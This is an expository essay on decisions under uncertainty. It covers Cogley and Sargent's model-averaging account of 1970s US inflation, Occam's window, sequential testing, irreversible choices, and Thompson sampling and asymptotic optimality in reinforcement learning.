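εD > (1 − ε)g, or equivalently D/g > (1 − ε)/ε.

For the town, D/g is 199, while the odds against the improbable hypothesis are only 49 to 1. The same inequality gives the rescuers' threshold of 0.9, since their D/g is 9. If new evidence cuts a small ε to a tenth of its value, D has to be about ten times as large to justify caution. But if D is infinite, caution stays justified until something happens that the hypothesis ruled out, because Bayes' rule otherwise never reduces a weight to exactly zero.

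When a policy can be set anywhere along a range, an extreme loss under an improbable hypothesis moves the best choice towards what would be best if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the best inflation rate is zero under a central bank's favoured model and 8 per cent under a rival model with a weight of 0.02. Under each model, the loss is proportional to the squared distance from that model's best rate. If the two losses are equally steep, the bank should aim for 0.16 per cent. If the rival's loss is 49 times as steep, the bank should aim for 4 per cent, and if it is 1,000 times as steep, for 7.6 per cent.

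### Three models of inflation

US inflation rose slowly during the 1960s, stayed high through the 1970s with large swings, and fell quickly at the start of the 1980s. In *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, Cogley and Sargent (2004) ask why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took so long to bring it down. In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described a lasting trade-off, in which a country could have less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. The rival *natural rate hypothesis* holds that unemployment returns to a level that doesn't depend on average inflation, so keeping inflation high doesn't lower unemployment in the long run. The statistical evidence favoured the natural rate hypothesis by the early 1970s, but inflation stayed high for about another decade.

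Their explanation uses a hypothetical central bank that averages over three models of the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment:

| Model | Effect of higher inflation on unemployment | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | Can lower it permanently | 0.98 |
| Solow–Tobin | Can lower it for a time | 0.01 |
| Lucas–Sargent | Lowers it only when people did not expect the inflation | 0.01 |

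The last two models start with little weight because nobody had proposed them by 1960. Cogley and Sargent call the first two Keynesian.

The bank sets x, the systematic part of inflation, and actual inflation y is x plus a random error. In the Lucas–Sargent model, the gap between unemployment u and its natural rate u* is

u − u* = −a(y − x) + (effects of past gaps) + noise,

where a is positive. People expect x, so only the random error y − x affects unemployment. Inflation is costly and the bank gains nothing from x, so the best x under this model is always zero.

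The bank's loss in each quarter is the square of the unemployment rate plus the square of the annual inflation rate, both in per cent. The bank adds up these losses over an infinite future, discounting them at 4 per cent a year.

The data are quarterly figures from 1948 to 2002. The first twelve years supply the initial estimates of each model's coefficients. Each quarter from the start of 1960, the bank applies the rule it worked out the quarter before, observes actual inflation and unemployment, re-estimates the coefficients, and updates the three weights by Bayes' rule. It then finds the rule for x that minimises the weighted sum of the three expected losses.

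The Samuelson–Solow model had nearly all the weight throughout the 1960s. In the early 1970s unemployment rose along with inflation, contradicting the model's central prediction, and within five years its weight was close to zero. The weight of the Lucas–Sargent model rose from almost nothing in the late 1960s to about 0.5 by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. It stayed dominant until the early 1980s, after which the Solow–Tobin model was about as probable.

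### Why the bank kept inflation high

An agent that committed to the most probable model would have chosen zero systematic inflation from about 1975. The bank that averaged over all three models chose high inflation, often higher and more volatile than actual US inflation.

The reason lies in what the Keynesian models predicted if the bank held inflation at zero whatever happened to unemployment. Suppose that under such a rule a rise in unemployment is multiplied by μ every quarter. The squared rise is then multiplied by μ², while discounting multiplies each quarter's loss by β, which is about 0.99. The total loss is proportional to

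1 + βμ² + (βμ²)² + (βμ²)³ + …,

which is finite only if βμ² is below 1. With this β, μ has to be below about 1.005. According to Cogley and Sargent, the largest μ in the mid-1970s was about 1.2, enough to double a rise in unemployment within a year. The expected loss was therefore infinite under that model, and also under the mixture, however little weight the model had.

Zero inflation was explosive in this sense under the Solow–Tobin model until 1976, and under the Samuelson–Solow model for most of the time from 1975 to 1985. Apart from brief intervals, its expected loss was finite under both models only from 1985. The bank's policy stayed close to the best policy under the model in which zero inflation was explosive, first Solow–Tobin and then Samuelson–Solow, and the most probable model had little influence.

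The bank did plan to reduce inflation, but slowly. At the end of 1975 its rule would have lowered inflation from 7.75 to 6.25 per cent over two years, and at the end of 1979 from 9.75 to 6.25 per cent. Under the Keynesian models, cutting inflation straight to zero would have raised unemployment to Great Depression levels, while the gradual path would have kept it at ordinary levels. The mixture's forecast of unemployment was nearly identical to the Lucas–Sargent forecast. So the bank expected the Lucas–Sargent model to be right, but chose the gradual path to protect itself in case that model was wrong.

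When Cogley and Sargent raised the initial weight of the Solow–Tobin model from 0.01 to as much as 0.6, the inflation rate recommended for the 1970s hardly changed.

New evidence affected the policy by changing the estimated coefficients of the two improbable Keynesian models. By the end of 1992, these re-estimated models predicted that zero inflation would raise unemployment by only a few percentage points. The bank therefore moved closer to zero inflation, even though the Lucas–Sargent model was less probable than it had been in the 1970s. QuantEcon's *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, an online lecture on an earlier book by Thomas Sargent, describes a related story without the Lucas–Sargent model, in which policymakers keep re-estimating a Phillips curve and choose lower inflation as the estimated trade-off gets worse.

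### The likeness to minimax

A *minimax* agent ignores the weights and chooses the policy whose worst result under any hypothesis is least bad. Cogley and Sargent point out that their bank behaves much like one, although it follows Bayes' rule throughout. They see a link to robust control, a branch of engineering that developed after engineers committed to one approximate model and found that controls designed to be optimal for it could destabilise the real system. The engineers then looked for controls that would keep the system stable under as many variations of the model as possible.

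Bayesian policy resembles minimax policy only while some losses are extreme. A minimax town would reinforce its dam even if the chance of a burst were one in a billion, whereas a Bayesian town would stop reinforcing it once the chance fell to one in 200. When the Keynesian models no longer predicted disaster, the weights the bank gave to the models affected its policy again, and its policy in the 1990s was a compromise between them.

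Real policymakers may also plan for the worst. Critics had compared the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's policy committee unfavourably with those of the Fed's own staff. In *A Defense of the FOMC*, Ellison and Sargent (2012) argue that the differences between the two sets of forecasts make sense if the committee's describe a worst case that it uses to make robust decisions. That interpretation is an assumption, and its good fit doesn't show that the committee thought this way.

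### Was the hedge a mistake?

The bank chose correctly given its weights and its predicted losses. But if the Lucas–Sargent model was right, the choice did a lot of harm, because the inflation did not reduce unemployment. By the bank's own measure, 8 per cent inflation with 6 per cent unemployment is as bad as stable prices with 10 per cent unemployment, since 8² + 6² = 10².

A hedge that sacrifices a lot can be worthwhile even if it turns out to be unnecessary, just as insurance can be worthwhile for someone whose house doesn't burn down. But the case for this hedge depends on an infinite loss, which is hard to take literally. If unemployment starts at 6 per cent and rises by one point, and the rise then grows by a fifth every quarter, unemployment will exceed 100 per cent of the workforce in little over six years.

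For a rough calculation with a large but finite loss, suppose the choice is between 8 per cent inflation and none, and that unemployment is normally 6 per cent. If the Lucas–Sargent model is right, inflation raises each quarter's loss from 36 to 100. If a Keynesian model is right, suppose that zero inflation raises unemployment to 25 per cent, about its level in the worst year of the Depression, for as long as the inflation would otherwise have lasted. Each quarter's loss is then 625 instead of 100. With D = 525 and g = 64 in the inequality, inflation is the better choice only if the Keynesian models have a combined weight above about 11 per cent. By 1975 they had much less. On these figures, fear of another Depression would therefore not have been enough to justify the hedge without a forecast that unemployment would rise without limit.

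Heavier discounting could make the loss finite, but Cogley and Sargent calculate that the bank would need a discount rate of about 45 per cent a quarter, which is absurd. Annual discount rates of up to 20 per cent changed the recommendations only slightly, except briefly in 1975 and 1976, when zero inflation became more attractive.

A more doubtful assumption is that the bank evaluates each rule as if it were permanent, though the bank knows it will choose again next quarter. A year of zero inflation, followed by a rule that stabilises all three models, has a finite expected loss, so the infinite loss rules out only a permanent commitment to ignore unemployment. The bank also ignores what it would learn from a trial of low inflation. *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005) found little value in deliberate experiments in a simpler case with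 two models and known coefficients.

The bank also treats its latest estimate of every coefficient as exact, which makes its policy very sensitive to small revisions. At one date in the mid-1970s both Keynesian models were explosive under zero inflation, and the recommended inflation rate rose sharply. A few quarters later neither was, and for a single quarter the recommendation was close to zero. Accounting for uncertainty about the coefficients would not have solved the problem. The bank's posterior gives some probability to coefficients of any size, including values that make the models explosive, so every permanent rule would have had an infinite expected loss and the bank could not have ranked them.

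The estimated rise in unemployment needed to lower inflation also depended heavily on which variable the regression predicted. Suppose inflation and unemployment each have a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of −0.1. In a regression that predicts inflation from unemployment, an extra point of unemployment goes with 0.1 points less inflation, so lowering inflation by one point seems to require ten more points of unemployment. In a regression that predicts unemployment from inflation using the same data, one point less inflation goes with only 0.1 points more unemployment, which is 100 times smaller.

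The correlation between inflation and unemployment moved towards zero in the early 1970s. With the Keynesian models fitted the first way, Cogley and Sargent estimate that, at the end of 1975, lowering inflation by one point for two years would have meant losing 58 per cent of a year's output under Samuelson–Solow and 25 per cent under Solow–Tobin. Fitted the second way, both models implied a loss of about zero, and their fit to the data was competitive. A bank that found its policy depended on an explosive forecast would have had good reason to check that forecast before making sacrifices to guard against it.

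### A bank with only one model

*Why Inflation Rose and Fell* (Primiceri, 2005) explains the same history without assuming that policymakers hedged. In this account, they use a single model, treat its latest estimates as exact, and go wrong because those estimates are poor.

In the 1960s, US policymakers put the natural rate of unemployment at 4 to 5 per cent, which later estimates suggest was too low, so they stimulated the economy too much. They also believed that inflation would largely fade by itself. The coefficients on past inflation in their Phillips curve added up to about 0.5, whereas in Primiceri's account the true sum is 1, which means that a rise in inflation persists until unemployment goes above its natural rate. When they finally raised unemployment, they still underestimated the natural rate, so they overestimated how far above it unemployment was. Inflation barely responded,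 and they concluded that reducing it would require ruinously high unemployment. Inflation came down in the early 1980s, after new data had lowered their estimate of the unemployment needed.

Primiceri tested this account more directly than Cogley and Sargent did theirs. He estimated the model's main parameters from the data. After a penalty for extra parameters, the model fits better than standard regressions of inflation and unemployment on their own past values. In a simulation where policymakers knew everything about the Phillips curve except the natural rate, inflation rose much less than it actually did. *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations* likewise finds that misjudging the natural rate, together with supply shocks, made policy too expansionary in the 1970s.

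Cogley and Sargent object that Primiceri doesn't explain why the Federal Reserve disregarded the Lucas–Sargent model, and that the high unemployment disinflation seems to require depends on which way one fits the Phillips curve. Primiceri replies that policymakers thought of themselves as controlling economic activity, with inflation as the result, so the Keynesian way of fitting the curve would be natural for them. The *Economic Report of the President* for 1979 supports this view of their beliefs. It argued against causing a recession because the two most recent ones had brought "only limited relief from inflation".

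Economists' writing from the time also seems to support Primiceri. Cogley and Sargent themselves note that the contributors to a 1978 volume on inflation gave the Keynesian models a high probability. One of its editors, Arthur Okun, estimated that lowering inflation by one point would reduce output by about 10 per cent of a year's total. That loss is well below those in the bank's Keynesian models, but people who believed the estimate had reason enough to avoid disinflation without an improbable hypothesis.

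Carboni and Ellison, however, estimated a model in *Learning and the Great Inflation* in which the Federal Reserve learns about the economy, and the data favoured a version in which policy responds to the Fed's own uncertainty. Cogley and Sargent may therefore have part of the history right. Still, their calculation is better evidence of what averaging over models can lead a central bank to do than of what the Fed was thinking. If Primiceri is right, the inflation of the 1970s resulted largely from committing to one model's estimates.

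### Dropping the improbable models

An agent can stop very improbable hypotheses from governing its policy by removing them from the mixture. The best-known rule for this is *Occam's window*, which Madigan and Raftery (1991) propose in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*. The agent drops every model that is less than 1/C as probable as the best one, where C is 20 in the paper's examples, and every model that has a more probable special case. It then averages over the remaining models as usual.

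Madigan and Raftery were working on statistical problems with too many models to average over. Ten variables can depend on one another in about 4 × 10^18 ways, even counting only models of a single common type. But they defend Occam's window on principle as well as for saving computation. They argue that scientists discard theories that predict much worse than their competitors, so a discredited model is no longer part of anyone's real uncertainty. The window can also prevent false discoveries. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models* (Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting, 1997) considers data with many candidate predictors, none related to the outcome. Standard methods often select some of them anyway, while Occam's window usually keeps the model with no predictors, either alone or with a few other models.

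Cogley and Sargent give a different reason for using it, which is that an agent with too many models may have no acceptable policy left. Suppose that in two models any error in the economy grows by half every quarter unless the bank responds, but raising interest rates shrinks the error in one model and enlarges it in the other. Any rule that stabilises the economy under one model then makes the error grow without limit under the other. Every rule has an infinite expected loss, so expected utility can't rank them. If the bank drops one model, some rules have a finite expected loss and it can choose among them. The three models of the Phillips curve never caused this problem, because some rule always stabilised all of them.

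The main objection to using the window for decisions is that it depends only on probabilities. With a cutoff of 20, it would exclude the hypothesis that the dam will burst, because the odds against it are 49 to 1. The town would then save 1 million dollars but accept an expected loss of 4 million. Madigan and Raftery note that other authors suggest values of the cutoff C from 10 to 100, or 1,000 for forensic evidence in criminal cases. A stricter standard for criminal trials makes sense only if the right cutoff depends on the harm an error would do.

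The models outside the window may also have a high combined probability, as Madigan and Raftery acknowledge. If the best model has a probability of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each, the window keeps only the best model and discards 90 per cent of the probability.

In the inflation study, a cutoff of 20 would have removed both Keynesian models once the Lucas–Sargent model had more than about 95 per cent of the weight, and the bank would have gone to zero inflation in the mid-1970s. But the same cutoff would have removed the Lucas–Sargent model in 1960, when the Samuelson–Solow model was 98 times as probable. The bank could have recovered only if it had kept updating the weights of the models it had dropped. An agent that uses the window should therefore exclude hypotheses from the current decision without deleting them.

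A better cutoff would also depend on the losses, as the bound εR does. But that bound requires a believable limit on R, the most that the choice of policy could matter, and the bank's calculation had no such limit. In the rough comparison between 8 per cent inflation and none, hedging against unemployment of 25 per cent was justified only if the Keynesian models had a weight above 11 per cent. If the danger was unemployment of 100 per cent, the highest possible, a weight of about 0.6 per cent would have been enough.

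## Committing in order to learn: stopping rules and acting on one sampled hypothesis

The central bank that averaged over three models of inflation had to set a policy every quarter with whatever evidence it had. Many agents can delay a decision to gather more evidence. A doctor can order another test, and a company can keep comparing two versions of a website. These agents need a rule for when to stop gathering evidence and decide. Sometimes an agent can get evidence only by acting, in which case following a single hypothesis for a while can be a good way to learn.

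### When to stop testing

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and an agent has to decide which. It could fix the number of tosses in advance and go with the majority. To be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, it would need about 65 tosses.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) instead lets the agent check the evidence after every observation. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data so far under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Let α be the tolerated chance of accepting the first hypothesis when the second is true, and β the tolerated chance of the opposite error. The agent accepts the first hypothesis when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts the second when it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise makes another observation.

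With both error rates at 5 per cent, the upper threshold is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Every sequence of tosses that leads the agent to accept the first hypothesis is at least 19 times as probable if that hypothesis is true as if it is false. The same bound holds for the sum of these probabilities, so the agent is at least 19 times as likely to accept the hypothesis when it is true as when it is false. Since the coin problem is symmetric, the chance of error is at most 1 in 20.

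Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. A lead of 7 gives a ratio of 17.1 and a lead of 8 gives 25.6, so the agent commits when either side leads by 8. It is wrong with probability 1/(1 + 25.6), or 3.8 per cent. Counting a wrong commitment as a lead of −8, the final lead averages about 7.4. Each toss moves the lead 0.2 in the right direction on average, so the test takes about 37 tosses on average. A fixed sample with the same error rate would need about 76.

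A fixed sample wastes tosses when the early ones are decisive. It can also end with 33 heads and 32 tails, which is almost no evidence. The sequential test always ends with the same posterior weight, 0.96 if the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start. The number of tosses has no upper limit, though, and about one run in eight takes more than 65. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

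The proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. If the coin is in fact fair, the agent tosses it 64 times on average and ends up 96 per cent sure of a false hypothesis.

### What further evidence is worth

The tolerated error rates should depend on what errors and observations cost. If a wrong answer costs as much as a given number of tosses, the best rules are these:

| Cost of a wrong answer, in tosses | Lead at which to commit | Average number of tosses | Chance of error |
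|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 4 | 13 | 16% |
| 400 | 8 | 37 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 54 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 80 | 0.15% |

The general rule is to commit when the expected benefit of more evidence is smaller than the loss from gathering it. When the loss from an error rises from the equivalent of 100 tosses to 10,000, the agent needs only about six times as many tosses, because each extra point of lead cuts the odds of error by a third.

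"Further evidence" has to mean the best plan for gathering more, which may be very valuable even if the next observation alone is worthless. Suppose heads lead by one. Another toss will either increase the lead to two or bring it back to zero, and either way choosing 0.6 is at least as good as choosing 0.4. One toss therefore can't improve the decision, but if an error is as bad as making 400 tosses, the agent should keep tossing until the lead is 8. Likewise, the rescuers at the mine could benefit from two reports but not from one.

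An agent with a limited number of steps can find the best plan by *backward induction*, working out what to do at the last step, then at the one before it, and so on back to the present. Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* for a simulated forager that repeatedly chooses between two patches of food. At each step the forager can either look for more evidence about which patch is better or commit to one. Committing also provides evidence, because the forager finds out whether it gets a reward. The better patch may change before the next choice. A forager that maximised reward got slightly more food on average than one that maximised information, but the information-seeker's results were more consistent.

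### Choices that cannot be undone

An agent should want stronger evidence before making an irreversible choice. Suppose a council can open a quarry in a wild valley. The quarry would bring in 10 million dollars over the next decade. After that, it would either bring in another 60 million or, if the valley proves valuable as wilderness, cause a net loss of 40 million. The two cases are equally likely, and a survey will reveal which one holds within the decade.

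The council should wait for the survey, because it can then open the quarry only in the good case, which is worth 30 million on average. Opening the quarry now is worth 20 million on average, which is still better than never opening it. To justify opening at once, the first decade would have to bring in more than 20 million.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this extra reason for preservation, which economists call *quasi-option value*. In the example, this value is 20 million because waiting gives the council an even chance of avoiding a loss of 40 million. The argument doesn't assume that the council dislikes risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asks how the idea relates to Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's later theory of investment, in which there is also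 a positive option value when investments are uncertain and irreversible.

The OECD lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the council could restore the valley for less than 20 million, it should open the quarry at once and close it if the survey went badly. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the council could learn the valley's value only by quarrying there, it would learn nothing by waiting, and opening the quarry would again be the best choice.

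### Exploring first and committing afterwards

A company that doesn't know which of two website layouts earns more can find out only by showing both to visitors, and it loses some profit each time a visitor sees the worse one. Many companies show both for a while and then permanently keep the apparent winner. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) calculated how much profit this loses compared with a strategy that never has to commit.

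In their model, the profit from each visitor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the two layouts' average profits differ by Δ. If T is the number of visitors, the regret of each kind of strategy in a long run is at best about C × (ln T)/Δ, where C is:

| What the company knows | Never has to commit | Tests until sure, then commits | Tests for a fixed time, then commits |
|---|---|---|---|
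| The size of Δ, but not which layout is better | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 2 | 4 | No length works for every Δ |

With a million visitors and a Δ of 0.2, (ln T)/Δ is about 69. A company that doesn't know Δ therefore has a regret of about 138 units of profit if it stays flexible and 276 if it commits permanently.

The constants in the top row follow from Wald's test. A company that commits to the wrong layout loses Δ on nearly every remaining visitor, so it can accept an error rate of only about 1/T. To reach that rate, a sequential test needs about (ln T)/Δ² pairs of visitors, one for each layout. The company loses Δ on each pair, so the regret is (ln T)/Δ. A fixed test needs four times as many pairs.

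A strategy that never commits shows the leading layout to most visitors, so it estimates that layout's average almost exactly without adding regret. It only has to determine whether the other layout is Δ worse or Δ better. These possibilities are 2Δ apart, and one visitor to the weaker layout provides as much evidence as two pairs did in the alternating test, so the regret is half as large.

When the company doesn't know Δ, it can use an *upper confidence bound*. It scores each layout by its average profit so far plus a bonus of √((2/N) ln(T/N)), where N is the number of visitors who have seen that layout, and shows the next visitor the layout with the higher score. The bonus is larger for a layout that few visitors have seen, so the company returns to the weaker layout from time to time, but less and less often.

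The comparison assumes that a company testing the layouts shows them in turn. If the company could use any rule during the test, it could run the flexible strategy and call the whole month a test. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the constants and makes the same restriction for the same reason.

These results apply to long runs. In simulations with a Δ of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues found that testing until sure and then committing did very well at first. It fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, or well over 250 visitors in this case. The disadvantage can also be smaller with more than two options. If one layout is best and nine others are equally bad, a well-designed test followed by commitment has at most a third more regret than the best flexible strategy.

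Permanent commitment therefore doubles the regret, but the regret still grows only with the logarithm of T. A company should commit if maintaining both layouts for the rest of the month would cost more than the 138 units of profit that flexibility saves.

### Drawing one hypothesis at random

An agent can also commit for a limited time and then choose again. William Thompson proposed one way to do this, now called *Thompson sampling*, in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials. The agent draws one hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior weight, takes the action that is best under it, updates the weights and draws again. If a treatment has a 10 per cent chance of being the best one, the next patient has a 10 per cent chance of getting it. As evidence against the treatment builds up, doctors use it less often, without needing a separate rule for when to stop. *A Tutorial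 on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes uses from recommending products to finding the shortest route through a network.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls the method a heuristic, and nobody derived it from a principle of optimal choice. The paper uses dynamic programming, the mathematics behind backward induction, to work out what the method optimises.

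Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, studied a version for tasks with many steps, which Malcolm Strens had suggested in 2000. The task is a series of episodes of known length. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a hypothesis k from the posterior and works out the best policy for it, πₖ. It follows πₖ until the episode ends, then updates the weights and draws again. This is much easier than finding the Bayes-optimal policy, because the agent plans for only one hypothesis at a time.

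Osband and colleagues' analysis starts from the fact that, given everything the agent has observed, the true hypothesis h and the drawn hypothesis k have the same probability distribution. The best result possible under h is therefore, on average, the same as the best result possible under k:

E[V(h, πₕ)] = E[V(k, πₖ)].

The regret in an episode is V(h, πₕ) − V(h, πₖ), so the expected regret equals the expected value of

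V(k, πₖ) − V(h, πₖ).

This is the gap between the result that k predicts for πₖ and the result πₖ actually achieves. On average, then, the agent loses only as much as its results fall short of k's prediction, and such shortfalls are evidence against k. The rescuers at the mine couldn't benefit from this because they had to act only once, so any lesson would have come too late.

Osband and colleagues prove that, with S states, A actions and episodes of τ steps, the total expected regret after T steps is at most of order τS√(AT ln(SAT)), so the average regret per step falls towards zero. The expectation is over the agent's prior, but they show that regret also grows more slowly than T for any group of hypotheses with a positive prior probability. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the method as minimax-optimal, which means no other method has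 a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

They also tested the method on a simulated river with six positions in a row. Swimming left, with the current, always works and leads to a small reward. Swimming right often fails but can lead to a much larger reward at the far end. With 20-step episodes, the sampling agent's regret over 10,000 steps was about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, which plans as if poorly understood actions were as good as the data plausibly allow. The sampling agent also had lower regret in randomly generated worlds, by a factor of about six with episodes and about fifteen without. Much of its advantage may come from UCRL2's very cautious estimates, which allow for the worst error in every state at once.

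### Why the agent must not redraw at every step

Suppose a corridor has 20 doors and a prize at the far end worth 1 or −1 with equal probability. At each door the agent can go on or leave with nothing. The best policy is to walk to the end if the prize is worth 1 and to leave at once if it is worth −1.

An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every door leaves with probability one half each time, so it reaches the end once in 2^20 episodes, or roughly once in a million. An agent that draws one hypothesis per episode reaches the end in half of its episodes, so it learns what the prize is worth after two episodes on average.

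*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses a chain of this kind and notes that going partway and then leaving has zero probability of being the best course. Blocking neither shaft was also not the best choice under any hypothesis, but it was certain to save nine miners, whereas an agent that turns back partway gains and learns nothing.

The effect is milder if the agent can turn around. In an example from *Better Optimism By Bayes*, the agent starts in the middle of a chain, x steps from each end, and knows only that one end has a reward. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders at random and takes about x² steps to reach an end. With x = 100, that is 10,000 steps, while an agent that picks a direction and sticks to it reaches an end in 100.

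Neural networks have the same problem. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) tested programs that kept several networks, each with its own estimates of how good the actions were. One version followed a single network for a whole episode, another picked a new network at every step, and a third combined all of them into one policy. Each program had 2,000 episodes to learn chains of various lengths, and only the version that followed one network per episode learned the long ones. A method that doesn't plan its exploration several steps ahead would need more than 500,000 episodes on average for a chain of 30 states. According to *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the best possible learning time for a similar chain of N states grows in proportion to N, while the time for methods that don't plan ahead in this way grows in proportion to 2^N.

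The Bayes-optimal policy avoids the combined policy's failure. If the agent expects to walk the corridor many times, going to the end on the first visit loses no reward on average and may reveal a prize that it can collect on every later visit. The Bayes-optimal policy accounts for this and goes to the end. Temporary commitment also gets the agent to the end, without requiring it to calculate the value of later visits.

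The agent also shouldn't commit for too long, because it keeps following πₖ even after the evidence counts against k. For tasks without natural episodes, Osband and colleagues have the agent sample a new hypothesis whenever it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. The agent therefore resamples often at first and less often as its experience grows.

### Learning to act well in the long run

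Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent has a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true one, but its environment may never repeat and may be only partly visible to it. It draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that contain nearly all the weight of discounted future rewards. If the agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, the next 459 steps contain 99 per cent of the weight. Leike and colleagues raise this percentage towards 100 over time, so each commitment lasts longer than the one before.

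They show that this agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*. Whichever hypothesis on the list is true, the average difference between the best expected reward possible from the current time on and the expected reward of the agent's own policy goes to zero as time passes.

The Bayes-optimal policy has no such guarantee. Imagine a forager who can dig up roots worth 0.5 a day or try some unfamiliar berries. The berries have a 5 per cent chance of being worth 1 a day, and are otherwise inedible and worth nothing. One taste would settle the question. If each day counts for 90 per cent as much as the day before, eating roots forever is worth 5. Trying the berries is worth

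0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.775.

The Bayes-optimal forager therefore eats roots today. Eating roots provides no evidence about the berries, so the calculation is the same tomorrow, and the forager never tries them. If the berries are good, the forager gets, every day for life, half of what was available. A forager who uses Thompson sampling will sooner or later draw the hypothesis that the berries are good, eat some, and learn whether they are.

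Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI has this weakness, since it isn't asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors are an extreme case. They blame discounting, because an agent that values the present more has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough. A more patient forager would try the berries. At a discount of 10 per cent a day, the berries need a 9 per cent chance of being good to be worth trying, but at 1 per cent a day they need only a 1 per cent chance. Leike and Hutter also note that the Bayes-optimal policy does become optimal in worlds where the agent can always get back to where it started, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit.

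Sampling works because the agent tests each surviving hypothesis by following its best policy. Suppose that k keeps a substantial weight. The agent will draw k again and again, and if k's predictions about πₖ are wrong, the results will eventually count against it. The true hypothesis h also keeps some weight, so the agent tries πₕ too and learns whether k is right about that policy. Late in the run, the values from that point on therefore satisfy

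V(h, πₕ) ≈ V(k, πₕ) ≤ V(k, πₖ) ≈ V(h, πₖ).

The middle step holds because πₖ is the best policy under k. So following πₖ is almost as good as following the truly best policy, even if k is false. For the forager who only eats roots, the first step fails. The hypothesis that the berries are inedible is never ruled out, and it is completely wrong about what would happen if the forager ate them.

This is consistent with the proof that the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected utility on the mixture. Given a 5 per cent chance that the berries are good, no policy is worth more than 5 on average, and the forager who never tries them gets exactly 5. Asymptotic optimality is a different standard, which requires the agent to succeed eventually under every hypothesis on the list, whatever its weight. Performance over any finite period doesn't affect it, so an agent that does badly for a thousand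 years and then acts perfectly forever is still asymptotically optimal.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which this difference is very large. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the other hundred always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which machine pays 1. Unless the agent is extremely patient, the Bayes-optimal policy is to play the first machine forever, which loses 1 unit per 100 rounds compared with the best machine. Thompson sampling never plays the first machine, because it isn't best under any hypothesis. It tries the others one by one, loses about 50 units before it finds the right one, and then needs about 5,000 more rounds to catch up with the Bayes-optimal policy.

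A guarantee about the number of mistakes would not reveal this loss. In the slot machine example, playing the machine that pays 0.99 counts as one mistake, the same as playing one that pays nothing. The title of *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) states a guarantee of this kind, which means that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best possible method.

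An agent can get some of the benefits of both methods by adding the mixture as another hypothesis. If the mixture has a weight of 99 per cent, a sampling agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy on 99 draws in 100. Leike and colleagues show that this can bring the agent's average result under the mixture arbitrarily close to the maximum. The agent keeps exploring because it still draws the other hypotheses occasionally, but it may take much longer to learn.

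An agent can also meet a long-run standard without drawing its hypothesis at random. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that uses minimum description length (MDL) to select a single hypothesis and interrupts its plans with bursts of random actions. In worlds without chance, it spends a shrinking share of its time on serious mistakes. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows that no program can meet even this weaker standard, so real agents can only approximate agents like this one.

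An agent that uses Thompson sampling never completely stops making mistakes. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses, and under each one a hidden path opens on a different date. The agent can't rule out future dates, so it keeps checking forever, even if the path never opens. Each check loses a little reward, but the checks become rarer.

### Traps

A *trap* is a situation with low rewards that the agent can never leave. Suppose the unfamiliar berries are either good or deadly, and that death means zero reward from then on. The forager who samples hypotheses will eventually draw the one under which the berries are good, eat them, and have a 95 per cent chance of dying. This behaviour still counts as asymptotically optimal. As *AIXIjs* (2017) explains, every policy is optimal for an agent in a trap, because no other policy would do better from there. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically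 optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might contain a treasure.

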